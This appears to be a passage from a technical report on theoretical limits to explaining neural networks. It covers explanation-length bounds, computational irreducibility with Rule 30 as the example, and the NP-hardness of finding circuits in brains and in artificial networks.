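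−log Q(y | x) + L + 2 log(L + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives output y in response to x. If y is the right answer, −log Q(y | x) is its surprise, which is low on average for a good system. L is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the system's response to x, from which a computer could calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output. In words, the surprise plus the length of the explanation must be about as large as the complexity of the right answer. Suzuki and Wang then average both sides over all the questions and answers in the environment.

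A faithful explanation helps to compress the answer. If the explanation gives the right answer a probability of one in eight, about three extra bits are enough to pick it out, because three bits distinguish eight possibilities. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand needs about ten. The explanation plus these extra bits is in effect a program that produces y, and no such program can be shorter than C(y | x).

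The right-hand side is never very large, however, because a program can produce any answer by containing it and printing it. C(y | x) therefore cannot exceed the length of y by more than a constant. For an answer of 1,000 characters, at seven bits each, the inequality requires at most about 7,000 bits of surprise and explanation combined, so an explanation as long as the answer would satisfy it.

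If a network always gives the same reply to a certain prompt, a copy of that reply can serve as the explanation, because it is enough to calculate every probability (1 for that reply and 0 for all others). Under Suzuki and Wang's definition this explanation is completely faithful, though it doesn't show how the network arrived at the reply. An explanation of the whole network must be at least as long as the longest one needed for any single prompt, give or take a constant, but that minimum may be only a page or two.

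The inequality is weaker still when a question has many good answers. Even a perfect model of human writing could not predict which poem a person would write about the sea, so it would assign a low probability to any particular one. The resulting surprise accounts for most of the poem's complexity and leaves little for the explanation to make up. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge the problem. They find that the inequality implies nothing about the length of an explanation if the complexity of the environment is measured by entropy, the average unpredictability of its answers. To show that their own measure can do better, they give the example of an environment with a single, fixed, very complex output. A machine that always recited the same million random digits would need an explanation about a million digits long, but it would not be much like a chatbot.

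Suzuki and Wang point out that treating a network's internal states as part of its output raises the limit, because it makes the output much longer. Treating a long list of questions as a single input also raises it. Suppose a network gives the telephone numbers of a million people, each a random seven digits, correctly and with complete confidence. The answers together have a complexity of about 23 million bits and the surprise is zero, so a full explanation of the network also needs about 23 million bits.

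This makes the balloon argument mathematically rigorous. It also shows where the length comes from, since nearly all of those 23 million bits are telephone numbers. The inequality holds whether the mechanism that looks them up is simple or baffling.

### Terabytes and paragraphs

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a less formal argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but people want an explanation they can hold in short-term memory, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. That would be a billionfold reduction. If such a reduction were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system.

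The size of a weight file, however, only puts an upper limit on the complexity of what the network does. If engineers trained a network with a trillion parameters to reply "no" to every prompt, its weights would fill about as much disk space as those of a capable chatbot, but one word would describe its behaviour. Ordinary networks also store information that makes no difference to their behaviour. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the file without changing the outputs. A layer of 1,000 units has so many equivalent orderings that about 8,500 bits of its description are redundant. That is a small amount for a layer that may have a million weights, but there are probably other redundancies.

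A large model might also be replaceable by a much smaller one. Lillicrap and Kording cite SqueezeNet, a network that classified photographs about as accurately as the well-known AlexNet with a fiftieth of the parameters. SqueezeNet computes a different function, so it isn't a shorter description of AlexNet, but it shows that the task required far fewer parameters than AlexNet had. The extra parameters in a big network may make it easier to train and be unnecessary afterward. However, Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that researchers could not readily shrink networks for a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand even the smallest ones.

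The counting argument does not show that trained networks are incompressible either, because they are not random functions. At seven bits per character, there are 2⁷⁰⁰ possible 100-character prompts. A table giving a random yes or no for each would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any network that fits on a disk therefore belongs to the tiny fraction of functions that can be described in far fewer bits than their tables. Training also favours regularity. If a coin toss decided each answer, studying a trillion answers would not help predict the next. A network that does well on text it has never seen must have learned patterns that continue beyond its examples. This is a reason to expect some compact structure in a trained network, but describing that structure may still take more than a paragraph.

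The more troubling point in AI Frontiers is that a short account of a model's main tendencies may omit the rare situations in which it behaves dangerously. The article argues that much of a model's complexity exists to deal with such situations. The English past tense is a harmless example. "Add -ed" covers nearly all verbs in two words, but getting "went", "sang" and "thought" right also requires a list of roughly 200 irregular verbs. The list takes up nearly the whole explanation but covers only a small share of verbs, including many of the most common ones.

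A partial explanation that is right 99 per cent of the time may still be a poor basis for trusting a system with people's lives. The obvious remedy is to make the explanation longer, and an explanation can be long without being hard to understand, as a list of 200 verbs is. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the poor results of mechanistic interpretability so far also count against short explanations, but those results are evidence of what researchers have managed to find, not of how long the best explanation would be.

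### "If there were rules, we would have written them"

AI Frontiers also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, turns this thought into a proof by contradiction about large language models. If someone could fully explain such a model, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge as if–then rules. But experience shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models. So no set of rules can cover everything a language model does, and Cheng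 concludes that the valuable part of its ability is exactly the part that rules cannot capture.

The proof uses "expert system" in two senses. Experience shows that the expert systems people built were weaker than today's language models, but Cheng's conclusion requires every possible set of readable rules to be weaker, including sets nobody has written. Specialists in the 1980s had to produce rules by examining their own thoughts, with no working model to take apart, so rules they missed might still be found by studying a trained network. Hinton's remark has the same gap. It is good evidence that the rules for spotting pedestrians are too complex for people to think up unaided, but weaker evidence that nobody could extract rules from a network that already spots them.

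Cheng argues that more effort alone would not remove the obstacle, because language is made of separate symbols and so can never capture quantities that vary continuously and all affect one another. In the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, for example, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed a moment earlier.

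Physicists often describe continuous change with short laws. Every planet pulls on every other planet, and the pulls change continuously as the planets move, but Newton's law of gravitation describes them all in one line of symbols. Predicting the motions from this line can still take a great deal of calculation. A language model runs on digital chips that store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so its behaviour already follows from a finite list of discrete rules. Nobody can understand this list because it is much too long and badly organised, not because of any continuity in the network.

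The last step also goes too far. Even if no readable set of rules covered everything a language model can do, rules might still cover a large share of the tasks it does better than an expert system. Cheng does not dismiss such partial explanations, and thinks interpretability research is worthwhile because it can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

### Long explanations and short recipes

One person with no notes could not cope with Suzuki and Wang's 28 billion bits, but people who share the work can cope with far more text than any of them could read, provided it is well organised. A doctor who looks up a rare disease needs a reliable index and the relevant chapter, but doesn't need to have read the others.

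Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation could still be interpretable if it were regular. They reply that a regular text has a short equivalent. For example, a single line of code can write "01" a million times. If their theorem rules out a short explanation, it therefore rules out a long, repetitive one as well. This is correct, but a text can be organised without being repetitive. A dictionary has too little repetition to be reduced to a page, yet its alphabetical order lets anyone find a word in seconds. An explanation of a network could be like this if its parts made sense separately, so that someone could check the chapter on arithmetic without first mastering the one on French.

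Conversely, a very short description can be useless as an explanation. In 2017 the company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a network that learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Anyone with the training program, the rules of Go and the random numbers used in training could in principle reproduce its weights exactly. Since a short program can also generate the random numbers, the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained network may be no more than that of a modest piece of software. By this measure the network is simple, and its weights contain hardly any information beyond what is already in the training program and the rules.

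Yet the recipe doesn't explain why the network ranks one move above another, or what would go wrong if a particular unit failed. So Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study learning rules, like the small size of the genome, offers limited reassurance that networks and brains can be understood. Understanding learning rules helps engineers build a better network or adapt one to a new task. But to find out from the recipe how the finished network will respond to a position, one has to train it through millions of games and then run it. Kolmogorov complexity leaves out this work because it measures a program's length, not its running time.

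## Whether behaviour can be predicted without running the system

The only known way to find out what network AlphaGo Zero's short recipe produces is to run the training. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its outcome always takes almost as many steps as the process itself. If brains and large networks are irreducible, even a perfect theory of them would not let anyone predict what they will do much faster than by running them.

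### A planet and a row of cells

The position of an idealised planet on a circular orbit is easy to predict without following it through every lap. If it circles its star once every 400 days, we can work out where it will be after 1,000,100 days by dividing by 400. The result is 2,500.25, so the planet will be a quarter of the way round its 2,501st lap. For a billion days ahead, the division is only a few digits longer.

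Wolfram contrasts such orbits with certain cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white in the simplest case, that all change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. In the automaton called Rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule is

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

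"Centre OR right" is 1 if at least one of those two cells is 1, and XOR gives 1 if the two things it compares are different. From a single black cell, the rule produces these rows:

```
step 0    0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 1    0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 2    0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
step 3    0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell at step 4 has a 1 directly above it, a 0 above and to the left, and a 1 above and to the right. Since 1 OR 1 is 1, and 0 XOR 1 is 1, the middle cell is black.

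The middle column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and no one has found a pattern in it. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that 500,025,038 of its first billion cells are black, which is almost exactly half. Finding the colour of the nth cell by running the rule takes work that grows with n², so going ten times as far takes about a hundred times as long.

A very similar automaton, Rule 150, has a shortcut, though nobody knows a comparable one for Rule 30. Rule 150 adds the three old cells and takes the remainder after dividing by 2. Rule 30 does the same with one extra term in the sum, centre × right. Under Rule 150 the middle column is always black. A cell in the column beside it is black if its row number, counting from 1, ends in an odd number of zeros when written in binary. A million ends in six zeros in binary, so the cell in the millionth row is white.

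### What is proved and what is suspected

Wolfram spent a long time looking for a direct way to compute the cells of Rule 30, and his failure first led him to the idea of irreducibility. He later tried statistical tests and neural networks, which also failed. But he only suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible. In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answering three questions about the middle column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n.

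Failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists, because a shortcut can stay hidden for a long time. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute a distant digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, which people had assumed was impossible. His method still requires work at least proportional to n for the nth digit, so the digits of π are not as easy to predict as the planet's position.

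Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30 can both end up repeating. Her proof uses the fact that anyone who knows two neighbouring columns can calculate every column to their left, one at a time. If both columns repeated, everything to their left would have to repeat too, but the starting row makes that impossible. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column ever settles permanently on one colour if the starting row has a finite number of black cells. It leaves open whether a column could end up alternating between black and white.

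Rule 150's trick needs only a machine with four internal states, which reads the binary digits of the row number, starting from the last, and gives the colour. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this type would need at least 8,191 states to produce the middle column of Rule 30, which rules out some simple formulas. None of these results answers any of the three prize questions.

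In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. It follows that no single method can predict every program in far fewer steps than the program takes. But the theorem doesn't identify which programs are hard to predict, and Wolfram notes that almost all the proven lower bounds on the work a particular computation needs are very low. The automaton Rule 110 can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row, but even the proof of this doesn't establish how hard it is to predict from one given row.

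Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence implies that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple will tend to be irreducible. The principle is a conjecture. Wolfram has found one class of systems that look complex but are reducible, though he strongly suspects that such cases are very rare. Nobody has proved that a brain or a language model is irreducible.

### Irreducibility is not chaos

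A chaotic system is hard to predict for a different reason: tiny differences in its starting state grow until they change the outcome. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give an example from population biology. Let x be the size of a population on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that each generation determines the next by the formula

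next x = 4x(1 − x)

If x starts at 0.51, it is about 0.53 after ten generations. If it starts at 0.52, it is about 0.996.

Yet this chaotic process has a shortcut. The value after n generations is

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x₀)

where x₀ is the starting value. The formula goes straight to any generation, provided we know x₀ to enough decimal places. What stops us from predicting a real population this way is missing information. With an irreducible process we could have all the information and still have to do the work, which is how Wolfram distinguishes his idea from chaos theory.

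Rule 30 is also sensitive to its starting row. Condrey shows that a change to a cell on the left travels one cell to the right at every step. If we add a second black cell 100 places to the left of the original, the middle column first differs at step 100. But in the prize problems we know the starting row exactly, so this sensitivity doesn't explain why the column is hard to predict.

Predicting a brain's behaviour could take too much computation. It might also be impossible even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can measure a brain's state exactly and chaos could amplify small errors. For an artificial network, researchers know every weight and every word of the prompt. The only missing information is the rounding differences between chips and the random numbers that many chatbots use to choose their words. If the network's behaviour is otherwise hard to foresee, the reason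 must be the amount of computation required.

### From ecosystems to networks

In 2022 Peter Park, a researcher with a background in biology and the social sciences, argued that irreducibility severely limits what anyone can learn by looking inside large networks. His main concern was future AI with general abilities like a person's. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The best comparison for a large network is a biological system, because training and evolution both produce intricate structures that nobody designed.
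2. Ecosystems are often irreducible. Here Park relies on the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues, who give three causes: nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter to a species, ecological communities are complex, and new kinds of state can arise, such as a niche that did not exist before.
3. Similar causes operate in brains and in large networks as they interact with their surroundings.
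4. So the most efficient way to predict what such a network will do in an environment is to run it in exactly that environment. Data about its internal workings provide no shortcut.

Park accepts that simplified models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, but thinks those predictions will nearly always be narrow. One of the best examples in biology is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females, which is precise but covers only one of countless traits. Park also points out that biologists learned the purpose of animals' sex drive mostly by watching how animals behave. They still know little about which genes produce it, and he expects the inner workings of networks to be similarly unhelpful. He cites the Human Brain Project, a costly attempt to simulate a brain, as a warning.

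The second step is weaker than it looks. Park's examples of unpredictability include how ecosystems respond to climate change and to invasive species. Ecologists don't know all the species, all the interactions or next year's weather, so these responses would be hard to predict even if every ecosystem had a shortcut. Not being able to list the relevant features is also a lack of information. One reader who shared Park's pessimism objected that ecosystems are worse than irreducible, because noise and chaotic effects prevent anyone from simulating them faithfully at all. That may be true of a forest, but it isn't true of a neural network, because researchers can copy every number in it.

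There is another gap in extending the argument from biology to neural networks. Irreducibility concerns how the work of prediction grows as a process runs on, but Kimi K3 sends each piece of text through the same 93 layers, however hard the question. Its work becomes open-ended only when it writes at length, since everything it writes becomes input for what follows. Even then, much of what a large model writes can be predicted with little computation. Engineers commonly speed up such models by having a much smaller model guess the next few words, which the large one then only has to check. The guesses are often right, though the words that matter most may not be predictable this way.

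### What readers replied

Several readers replied to Park on the page where he published the argument. One agreed that nobody will predict in detail what a very capable AI does without running it, but argued that useful predictions are still possible. For example, anyone who knows roughly how DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. If researchers examined the inside of an unfamiliar network and found that it searched through possible moves and gave high scores to winning positions, they could reasonably guess that it played chess well without watching it play.

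This reply shows that "prediction" can mean predicting each move or predicting the result. Someone can be confident of the result without being able to name a move, because many different sequences of moves lead to a win. Rule 30 also allows predictions of this sort. Its pattern widens by only one cell on each side at every step, so a cell 1,000 places from the middle must be white at step 999. The chess example is limited, however, because confidence that AlphaZero will win comes partly from its record, which was obtained by running it.

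Another reader objected that if no simplified model could make useful predictions about an irreducible system, people would be unpredictable too, yet we predict each other all the time from goals, habits and knowledge. For example, we expect a colleague who wants a promotion to turn up for the interview without knowing anything about her neurons. Park agreed completely and said he had meant instead that it is hard to identify a person's intentions from access to the brain alone. That claim is more defensible, but it concerns the difficulty of interpreting a mechanism, whereas irreducibility concerns how much calculation it takes to predict what a known mechanism will do.

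A third objection was that the concept of reducibility turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question, since some systems are easier to predict than others. The same reader noticed that Park sometimes required that predictions probably hold in new conditions and sometimes required a guarantee, which hardly any science outside fundamental physics can offer. Simplified models work poorly in ecology and well in chemistry. The reader saw reasons to expect either outcome for networks, because they are very complicated but experiments on them are easy to repeat exactly.

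The complaint about degrees is a fair criticism of Park's use of the term. Wolfram's prize question has a scale, because it compares the work of prediction with the number of steps, but Park offers no such measurement for a network. Wolfram does not doubt that a shortcut could save some of the work in Rule 30, or that it would be worth finding. Saving 90 per cent of the work would be very valuable to an engineer, but a process that allowed it could still count as irreducible if the remaining work grew just as fast with the number of steps.

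Park had already allowed that people might understand a large network in fine detail if they had enough time and computing power. In his replies he also conceded that research on networks' inner workings produces useful information, though slowly, and that a very lucky researcher might quickly find facts that support important general predictions. He ended up defending what this report calls a barrier in practice.

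His one remaining strong point is that even complete knowledge of a network does not include knowledge of the situations it will meet. Researchers cannot test the network in a world that does not exist yet, such as one in which someone has broken today's standard encryption, and an account that was right in every test might fail there. But this is partly a limit on knowing the future. A mechanic who understands a car's brakes cannot tell when the driver will use them, but still knows what will happen if the driver does.

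### Training as the source of the difficulty

Stein and Raidl distinguish the familiar problem of explaining a trained network's outputs from "learning opacity", our poor understanding of how the weights change during training. They attribute learning opacity to three features that training shares with complex natural systems: feedback, sensitivity to the starting weights, and sensitivity to the training data. They rule out lack of access as the cause because researchers have the complete learning algorithm, the data and the starting weights.

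A very small network shows how feedback works in training. It multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and the result by a weight w₂, and is trained to output 1 when its input is 1. After each attempt, the training procedure changes each weight in proportion to the error times the other weight. If the weights start at 1 and 0.5, the output is 0.5, and one training step might change them to 1.05 and 0.6. The next corrections then depend on these new values. If both weights start at 0, both corrections are 0 and the network never learns. In a real network, each correction can depend on billions of other weights.

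Experiments show similar effects on a larger scale. In work by He and colleagues, cited by Stein and Raidl, whether a network learned its task depended on one setting of the random draw that supplies the starting weights. Koh and Liang made a change to a single training image that was too small to see, and the retrained network changed its answers on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the training examples can also affect how fast a network learns and how well it performs afterwards.

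According to Stein and Raidl, these features impair different kinds of understanding. Sensitivity to starting weights and data impairs what they call pragmatic understanding, the ability to control a result and to anticipate its general character without calculating it exactly. Feedback makes it hard to find a workable theory of how the weights change, so researchers have to rely on experiments and statistics, which have their own weaknesses. For example, experiments can favour the result their designers want. Stein and Raidl leave open whether the features also impair a third kind, unifying explanation, which covers many cases with one pattern of argument. They know of no study that has tested whether explanations of training still hold when the data change.

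Stein and Raidl's evidence on starting weights is less discouraging than they suggest. Kaiming He and colleagues found the better setting by calculating how much the typical signal grows or shrinks from one layer to the next, rather than by trial and error. By their calculation, the older method shrinks the signal by a factor of about 1.4 per layer, or about 33,000 over thirty layers, which leaves the network almost nothing to learn from. They could therefore use a single average quantity to predict which kind of starting weights would fail, without following individual weights. Stein and Raidl themselves consider such coarse descriptions promising.

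They also conclude that some sources of opacity may be "irreducible", meaning that nobody could remove them without changing how networks learn. Wolfram uses the word in a different sense. Their conclusion doesn't show that a finished network must stay opaque, since its weights no longer change. Similarly, someone could work out how the carrying calculator adds without knowing how it was made.

### Explaining what nobody can foresee

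Rule 30 shows that a system can be unpredictable in detail even when it is fully explained. Everything the automaton does follows from one line of logic that anyone can learn in a few minutes. Yet if Wolfram is right, nobody will ever find a way to compute the value of a distant cell in the middle column much faster than by running the rule.

Understanding how a system works can leave important questions about its behaviour unanswered. For about forty years, people have understood how each cell of Rule 30 gets its colour, but they still don't know whether the middle column ever repeats. A researcher who understood every part of a language model might be unable to say whether it would ever give a certain dangerous answer in a billion conversations. Irreducibility is more of an obstacle to general claims like these, about everything a system will do in the long run, than to explaining how the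 system works.

Many general facts about a system's behaviour can be predicted without running it. A program that sorts a list of names has to go through the whole list to find which name comes in the middle, but anyone who understands the method knows beforehand that the names will end up in order. Programmers prove facts like this about their software without running it on every possible input. No method can do this for every program and every property, so whether it can be done for a particular network depends on how that network is organised.

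Beckage and colleagues say that ecologists can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, by tracing which event led to which, even where nobody could have predicted it. With an artificial network, researchers can also test an explanation of an answer they did not foresee, by disabling part of the network and running it again.

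## How hard it is to find the right explanation

Researchers can usually test a guess about an artificial network's mechanism in seconds, by disabling part of the network and running it again. But there are too many possible guesses to test them all. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one word of a text to another. The circuit for a given task could be any subset of these heads, and there are 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing a billion subsets a second would take about 50 million billion times the age of the universe, so researchers will not find a short and faithful explanation this way, even if one exists.

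A search through a large number of possibilities can still be fast. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, gives the example of finding the shortest route between two places. If 144 towns all have direct roads to one another, there are far more than 2¹⁴⁴ routes between any two of them. A standard method finds the shortest in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of towns, and 144 squared is only 20,736. The method is fast because it discards most routes without examining them. A similarly fast method may or may not exist for finding a circuit.

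### Polynomial, exponential and NP-hard

Computer scientists call a method polynomial if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it grows as 2ⁿ. Doubling the number of towns makes the route-finding method take about four times as long, but adding a single attention head doubles the number of subsets to test. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could test every subset in a model with only about ten more heads.

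Some problems seem to have no polynomial method, although their solutions are easy to check. Suppose we want to know whether a town has 20 people who all know one another. If someone names 20 people, we can check them by asking about 190 pairs, but finding such a group may take far longer. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems like this one, where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for it would let us solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. NP-hard problems that are also in NP are called NP-complete, and the acquaintance problem, known as clique, is one of them. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

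NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but those instances may be rare or artificial. Other instances are easy. For example, if nobody in a village has more than three acquaintances, we can see at once that the village has no group of 20 people who all know each other.

### How many experiments a brain would need

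Ramaswamy asks how much work it would take to understand how one animal's brain produces one behaviour, such as recognising an odour. He imagines an experimenter who has a complete wiring diagram, a record of every neuron's activity, and the power to stimulate or silence any set of neurons. After each experiment, a test shows whether the animal performed the behaviour correctly.

He calls a set of neurons a degenerate circuit if it still produces the behaviour when all other neurons are silent. The whole brain is one, and there may be many others. A degenerate circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it could produce the behaviour alone, and minimum if no other degenerate circuit in the brain is smaller. A vital set shares at least one neuron with every degenerate circuit, so silencing it always stops the behaviour.

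Ramaswamy then poses six problems. Three are to find degenerate circuits: one of a given size, a minimal one of a given size, and the smallest of all. The other three are to identify the single neurons that are vital by themselves, count the minimal vital sets of a given size, and find one of those sets. He calls an account of the brain comprehensive only if it would let us solve problems like these quickly. He proves that, unless P = NP, no general method can quickly produce such an account for every possible brain.

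The proof for the first question turns any acquaintance problem into a small imaginary brain. It has one neuron for each person, and two neurons are connected if their people know each other. A sensory neuron makes all of them fire once. A motor neuron then produces the behaviour if all of them have fired together, or if some k of them have fired twice in a row. A neuron fires the second time only if at least k − 1 of its neighbours fired the first time. If we silence all but k of these neurons, the remaining k can all fire twice only if each is connected to all the others, which means that the k people all know one another. So a quick way to find degenerate circuits of a given size in any brain would also solve clique quickly.

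Ramaswamy concludes that a comprehensive account can require exponentially many experiments, which is more than he proves. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time methods, but some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential, so he would need a stronger conjecture. His argument also applies to the total work of experimenting and calculating, not to the number of experiments alone. In the imaginary brain, the wiring diagram shows who knows whom, so a researcher who also knew how its neurons worked could find the smallest circuit by a very long calculation, without any experiments.

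The imaginary brain is also easy to explain. A few sentences can describe what every neuron does and why the motor neuron fires, just as one line of logic can describe Rule 30, but the brain's smallest circuit may be too hard to find. Biologists likewise understand how a heart pumps without knowing the smallest set of muscle cells that could keep it going. The theorem is more worrying for a brain that nobody understands yet, because neuroscientists often look for the neurons a behaviour needs as a first step towards finding its mechanism.

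An animal's lifespan also limits how many experiments researchers can run on its brain. Ramaswamy estimates that most animals of interest have more neurons than seconds to live. An 80-year human life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, or one for every 34 neurons, so researchers running one experiment per second could not silence each neuron even once. He considers a single individual because brains of the same species differ. This limit does not apply to artificial networks, since researchers can copy them and test the copies in parallel.

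Some weaker goals need very few experiments. Ramaswamy defines a quasi-minimal degenerate circuit as one that includes at least one neuron it can't do without. To find one, an experimenter can list all the neurons in any order. The behaviour occurs when none are silent and fails when all are, so if they were silenced one after another, there must be a neuron whose silencing would abolish it. The experimenter starts by silencing the first half of the list. If the behaviour survives, there is such a neuron in the second half, and if it doesn't, there is one in the first. Each experiment halves the stretch left to search, so about 37 are enough for 100 billion neurons. The circuit consists of the neuron found and all those after it on the list, and may still include billions that contribute nothing.

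A good theory could also save a lot of work. Suppose experimenters know that a behaviour depends on a synfire chain, a series of groups of neurons in which the neurons in each group fire together and set off the next group. They can then infer that silencing any one group will stop the behaviour, without searching through subsets of neurons.

### Searching for circuits in artificial networks

Researchers can already do almost everything to an artificial network that Ramaswamy's ideal experimenter could do to a brain. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) argues that this access doesn't make the right explanation easy to find, though many expect it to make artificial networks much easier to explain. The paper proves that finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a network's output is NP-hard,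 even if the set has to work for only one input. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) had already argued that understanding a cognitive system through its circuits would remain computationally hard even if every practical obstacle disappeared.

The 2024 proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Language models contain such networks as components, so the results also matter for anyone who searches a language model neuron by neuron. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to most of the things interpretability researchers look for. If P ≠ NP, these are the results for circuits that only have to work on a known set of inputs:

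| What researchers look for | Does a polynomial method exist? |
|---|---|
| A set of limited size that reproduces the output by itself | No |
| A set of limited size whose removal changes the output | No |
| A set of limited size that changes the output when held at a fixed value | No |
| A set of limited size that brings about another input's output when researchers copy in its activations from that input | No |
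| A set of limited size that overlaps every circuit able to produce the output by itself | No |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a given group | Only if the group is small |
| Neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and to none in another | Yes |
| A quasi-minimal circuit | Yes |

The problem is still hard when we look only for small circuits in shallow networks. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten neurons out of a million. Under another standard conjecture, the exponent of n in any general method's running time must increase with circuit size. The question about removing neurons from a group is easier because a group of 20 has only about a million subsets, however large the rest of the network is.

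Settling for a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't help much either. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close as we like in percentage terms. Similar conjectures also rule out polynomial-time methods that are only right with high probability. The 2024 proofs by Adolfi and colleagues don't rule out a cruder guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice as large as necessary. One could also let the circuit's output differ slightly from the network's, which Adolfi and colleagues leave for future work.

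Circuits that must work on every possible input are harder still to find, because even checking a proposed circuit is hard. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ cases to check. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that seem faithful on a test set can be wrong on other inputs.

Researchers can sometimes do this checking for a limited range of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verifiers, which are programs that can prove facts about a network for every input in a continuous range. They feed the same input to the network and a copy of the proposed circuit. The verifier then searches the range for an input that makes the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. If it proves that none exists, the circuit is faithful over the whole range. In tests on image networks, circuits found by the usual sampling methods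 stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input, while the circuits found with the verifier were proven to match throughout the range. These networks were standard test cases for verifiers and are tiny compared with a large language model.

Hadad and colleagues also show how much the word "minimal" can hide. Their toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- v₁ = x₂
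- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The output is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1, and it always equals x₂. Four different circuits reproduce it exactly:

| Kind of circuit | Example | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | v₁ to v₅ | Removing at least one particular part |
| Locally minimal | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any single part |
| Subset-minimal | v₂, v₄ | Removing any part or group of parts |
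| Smallest | v₁ | Removing its only part |

The locally minimal circuit is three times as large as it needs to be. Removing only v₂ or only v₃ breaks it, but removing both does not.

The weaker grades take little computation to find. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about eight checks, and finding a locally minimal one takes at most about 20,000. A popular automated method goes through a network's components one at a time and discards each one whose removal makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would also explain why its circuits often include superfluous parts. CircuitLasso, introduced in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), needs an amount of computation that grows with the square of the number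 of locations it examines. All these methods run in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, none of them is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network.

### Hard in theory, solved in practice

Engineers solve NP-hard problems every day. The best-known example is satisfiability, or SAT, which was the first problem proved to be NP-complete. It asks whether some combination of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A formula with 144 variables has 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, yet chip designers routinely run SAT programs on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables to check their designs for errors. These formulas have a lot of structure, and a program that works out why one combination failed can often rule out vast numbers of others.

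The same programs can fail on much smaller formulas. One formula with 420 variables encodes the claim that 21 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 20 holes. A child can see that this is impossible, but a standard SAT program without special tricks for such puzzles may run for longer than anyone can wait. So the number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a formula is to solve.

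Several of the searches for circuits that work on known inputs are NP-complete, so researchers could translate them into SAT formulas and use SAT solvers, as Adolfi and colleagues suggest. They could not do the same for circuits that must work on every input, and the formula for a large language model would be enormous.

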